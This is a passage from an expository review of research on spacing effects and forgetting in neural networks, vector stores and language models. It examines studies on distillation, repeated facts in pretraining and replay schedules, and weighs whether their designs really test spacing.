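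A learner that shows a spacing effect must therefore store something besides a memory's current strength. *Human-like Forgetting Curves in Deep Neural Networks* (Kline, 2025) describes Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's psychological theory, which distinguishes retrieval strength (how accessible a memory is now) from storage strength (how well it has been learned).

Weights that change at two speeds have the same effect. Suppose a memory is the sum of a fast part and a slow part, and its target is 1. Each presentation adds half of the remaining error to the fast part and a tenth to the slow part. The fast part disappears over a long gap, but the slow part stays.

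| | Massed | Spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow parts after the first presentation | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.10 |
| Error at the second presentation | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Fast and slow parts after the second presentation | 0.70 and 0.14 | 0.45 and 0.19 |
| Strength on an immediate test | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Strength after a long retention interval | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Massed practice works better at first, but spaced practice overtakes it later. The larger error after the gap plays the same role as effort in the third premise, because part of the correction goes into the slow part. If the gap is so long that the slow part disappears as well, the second presentation restores it only to 0.10, which is worse than massing.

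Jones, Scott and Mozer (2024), in *Human-like Learning in Temporally Structured Environments*, built an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) on this principle. It treats each weight as a sum of subweights with different learning and decay rates, and tracks how uncertain the learner should be about all of them together. They derived it from how an ideal learner should behave in an environment that changes on many timescales at once, as natural environments tend to. A recent change in the task then affects mainly the fast subweights, while the slow ones keep older knowledge.

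Their model fitted human data on learning, forgetting and spacing with almost no adjustable parameters. They also explored spacing in a deep network whose tasks recurred at different rates, but their one-page account gives no scores or retention intervals for that network. The evidence for a spacing effect is therefore stronger for the model of human memory than for the trained network.

Ordinary optimisers don't build in separate speeds, but some parts of a network do change faster than others, so the one-number argument doesn't rule out a spacing effect in neural networks. Only experiments can show whether there is one, and they would also have to measure how much a large correction damages other categories.

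### Vector stores

The clearest case of an unmatched retention interval comes from vector stores, databases that language models use as external memory. An embedding model converts each stored sentence into a list of numbers, and a search returns the sentences whose lists are closest to the query's. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, stored 100 facts three times each and tested retrieval on day 30 among 25,000 distractor sentences. They added random noise to each stored list, with more noise for older entries.

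| Spread of the three copies | Share of facts retrieved |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes | 23.0% |
| Up to 2 hours | 29.2% |
| Up to 2 days | 38.2% |
| Up to 2 weeks | 99.4% |

The order matches the human one, but the test date was fixed relative to the first copy. The newest copy was therefore 14 days old for the most widely spaced facts and 30 days old for the massed ones. Because noise grew with the square root of age, the newest massed copy had about 1.5 times as much noise as the newest copy of the most widely spaced facts. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows no more than that the latest trace is the freshest. Copies in such a store don't affect one another, so if the retention interval were matched, all the massed copies would be as fresh as the newest spaced one, and massing should do at least as well as spacing.

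The follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compared several kinds of memory using the same timing. Spaced facts were retained better than massed ones in a vector store (90.2% against 36.0%) and slightly better in a graph of linked sentences (99.6% against 92.0%). Keyword search retrieved everything in both conditions. When the facts were in a language model's prompt, the model recalled all of the massed ones and none of the spaced ones. The researchers attribute this to the filler text between the copies pushing the facts beyond the model's usable range. All these results concern retention of stored facts, and none shows that a gap makes a memory more durable.

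### Reviews of a missing digit

Kline trained a small network on handwritten digits, then removed every 8 from the training data and trained it for 80 more passes. To measure recall, Kline compared the network's internal activity with a stored prototype for each digit and converted the similarities into probabilities. Recall of the 8 fell from 0.29 to about 0.20 and then levelled off at around 0.18. Kline fitted a power law to the curve and likened it to human forgetting. But the score would be 0.10 if all ten prototypes were equally similar to the network's activity, so recall lost more than half of its margin above that baseline.

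In a second run, the program reviewed the 8 whenever its recall dropped to 80% of the original score. The intervals between reviews lengthened from 4 passes to 10, 10 and then 31. Kline sees a parallel to the spacing effect, but the experiment had no massed condition and didn't fix the retention interval. Each review also lasted until recall was back to its earlier peak, so the amount of practice varied. The intervals may have lengthened because recall after a review eventually rose above 0.45 while the threshold stayed at about 0.23, so recall had further to fall. The result shows that reviews restore retention of a category, as did the experiments on relearning.

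### A gap between teacher and student

*Right Time to Learn* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the spacing effect to modify distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. In standard distillation the teacher is trained beforehand, whereas in online distillation the two networks train together. In the spaced version of online distillation, the teacher trains alone for a stretch, typically one and a half passes through the data, then stays frozen while the student trains on the same batches. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer student reached 71.1% accuracy with online distillation and 72.4% with the spaced version. The average gain across the image datasets and networks in the main comparison was about two percentage points.

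The result concerns generalisation to new images at the end of training. There is no retention interval, because all the material stays in the training stream. The gap is also between two networks, and the time before the student sees an image again stays the same.

One of their control experiments is evidence against a close analogy. When the teacher kept a constant lead over the student, the gain over online distillation was not significant, although the teacher again trained on every batch well before the student. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how the teacher updates. Sun and colleagues suggest that a teacher that changes less often gives the student a steadier target. They also find that the student reaches a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights increase the loss less.

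Kang and colleagues tested wider intervals between repeats of an image, which is closer to the design of the human experiments. Wider intervals slowed forgetting up to a point, but intervals that were too long lowered accuracy, matching the rise and fall of the human curve. The researchers attribute the drop to excessive forgetting between repeats, which they measured by how much accuracy varied from one pass to the next. All the networks went through the same stream, so their retention intervals were roughly equal, and the result concerns accuracy on whole categories. However, longer intervals also meant that each image appeared on fewer separate occasions, because several altered copies of it shared a batch, whereas the human experiments keep the number of presentations fixed.

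### Repeated facts in language-model training

Language-model training is a natural setting in which to look for a spacing effect because the training text repeats many facts at irregular intervals. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo, a language model with public intermediate versions and training data. They inserted invented passages, for example about a government of Mars, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The ten repeats were either identical or paraphrased. They tested retention and generalisation with probes that used a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, or a conclusion that required combining several sentences.

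Each insertion immediately raised the log-probability of the right answer, and the gain then faded until the next insertion. Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrased ones, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the log-probability was similar for both. The share of the gain that survived fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps since the last insertion, so each doubling of that number reduced the share by about the same amount. The retention interval was the same for both kinds of repeat.

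Chang and colleagues extended this curve to the point where the gain would be entirely lost and called it the learnability threshold. The estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter with batches a sixteenth of the size. They argue that a model never learns a fact that returns at intervals longer than the threshold, however long training lasts, which would explain why language models know little about obscure subjects. But every repeated passage returned after 100 steps, so the experiment did not test the effect of gap length. Relearning savings are another reason for caution, because a fact can leave something in the weights after the model's answers no longer show it. Varying the gap between insertions while keeping the last one at the same step would test spacing cleanly with little change to the design.

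Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, varied the gap between repetitions of 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics. They trained a model with 100 million parameters and lengthened each pass by mixing in ordinary web text. The order never changed, so every passage returned after exactly one pass. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose with repetition, peaked, and then fell as the model overfitted.

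| Tokens between repeats | Share that is mathematics | Passes before accuracy peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 94% | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 84% | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | about 175 |

Doubling the gap again to 3.2 billion tokens changed little. In a separate run without repeats, the model at first did better on text it had trained on than on new text, but this advantage had largely faded after one to five billion tokens. The researchers conclude that a passage is worth repeating once the model has begun to forget it.

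The web text may account for much of the effect. The model did far worse when it trained on mathematics alone, with a gap of 0.8 billion tokens, than it did with a gap of 0.85 billion, although the gap was only 6% shorter. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is a confound. They also didn't match the time since the last repeat of a passage, though this matters less for a test on new problems.

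The two studies measure different things, so their advice on spacing seems to conflict. In one, the model has to recall rare facts, so it needs to see each fact again before it forgets the last mention. Longer gaps are recommended in the other, where the model has to solve new problems, because it gains little from text it still remembers and repeating that text too soon encourages memorisation. Human learners may not face this conflict to the same degree, as spacing helped the three-year-olds with both the old toys and the new ones.

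The material a model trains on during the gap may matter more than practice on the fact itself. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights? (2026)* describes an experiment in which a model learned a fact and then ten others, learning each from either one repeated statement or varied examples.

| How the model learned the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten facts learned from repeated statements | Accuracy on it after ten facts learned from varied examples |
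|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The retention interval was ten facts in every case. How the model learned the original fact made almost no difference to its retention, but how it learned the later facts changed retention about fivefold. Theories of the spacing effect in humans focus on what happens to a memory when its item is repeated, whereas retention in this model depended mainly on the material learned between learning the fact and being tested on it.

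*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) directly applies a schedule from human learning to language models that are being updated with new text. The schedule is adapted from SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for flashcard software. After each successful review, the interval before an example's next review grows from 1 step to 6, then typically to 15 and 38. If the model predicts the example badly, the interval returns to 1. In all the replay methods, old text made up about a fifth of each batch. The table shows accuracy on questions about old Wikipedia text.

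| Training | Model with 1.1 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Hardest examples first | 27.4% | Not tested |
| SuperMemo-2 schedule | 49.0% | 51.6% |

The schedule clearly improved retention, but this isn't evidence that wider gaps strengthen a memory. The schedule brings badly predicted examples back at once and postpones the others, so it changes how often each example returns as well as when. The time between an example's last review and the test also varies. The smaller model scored 11.7% on multiple-choice questions in the style of a well-known four-option test, where guessing would score 25%. This suggests that the model had also become worse at answering in the expected format, so its scores may partly reflect something other than knowledge.
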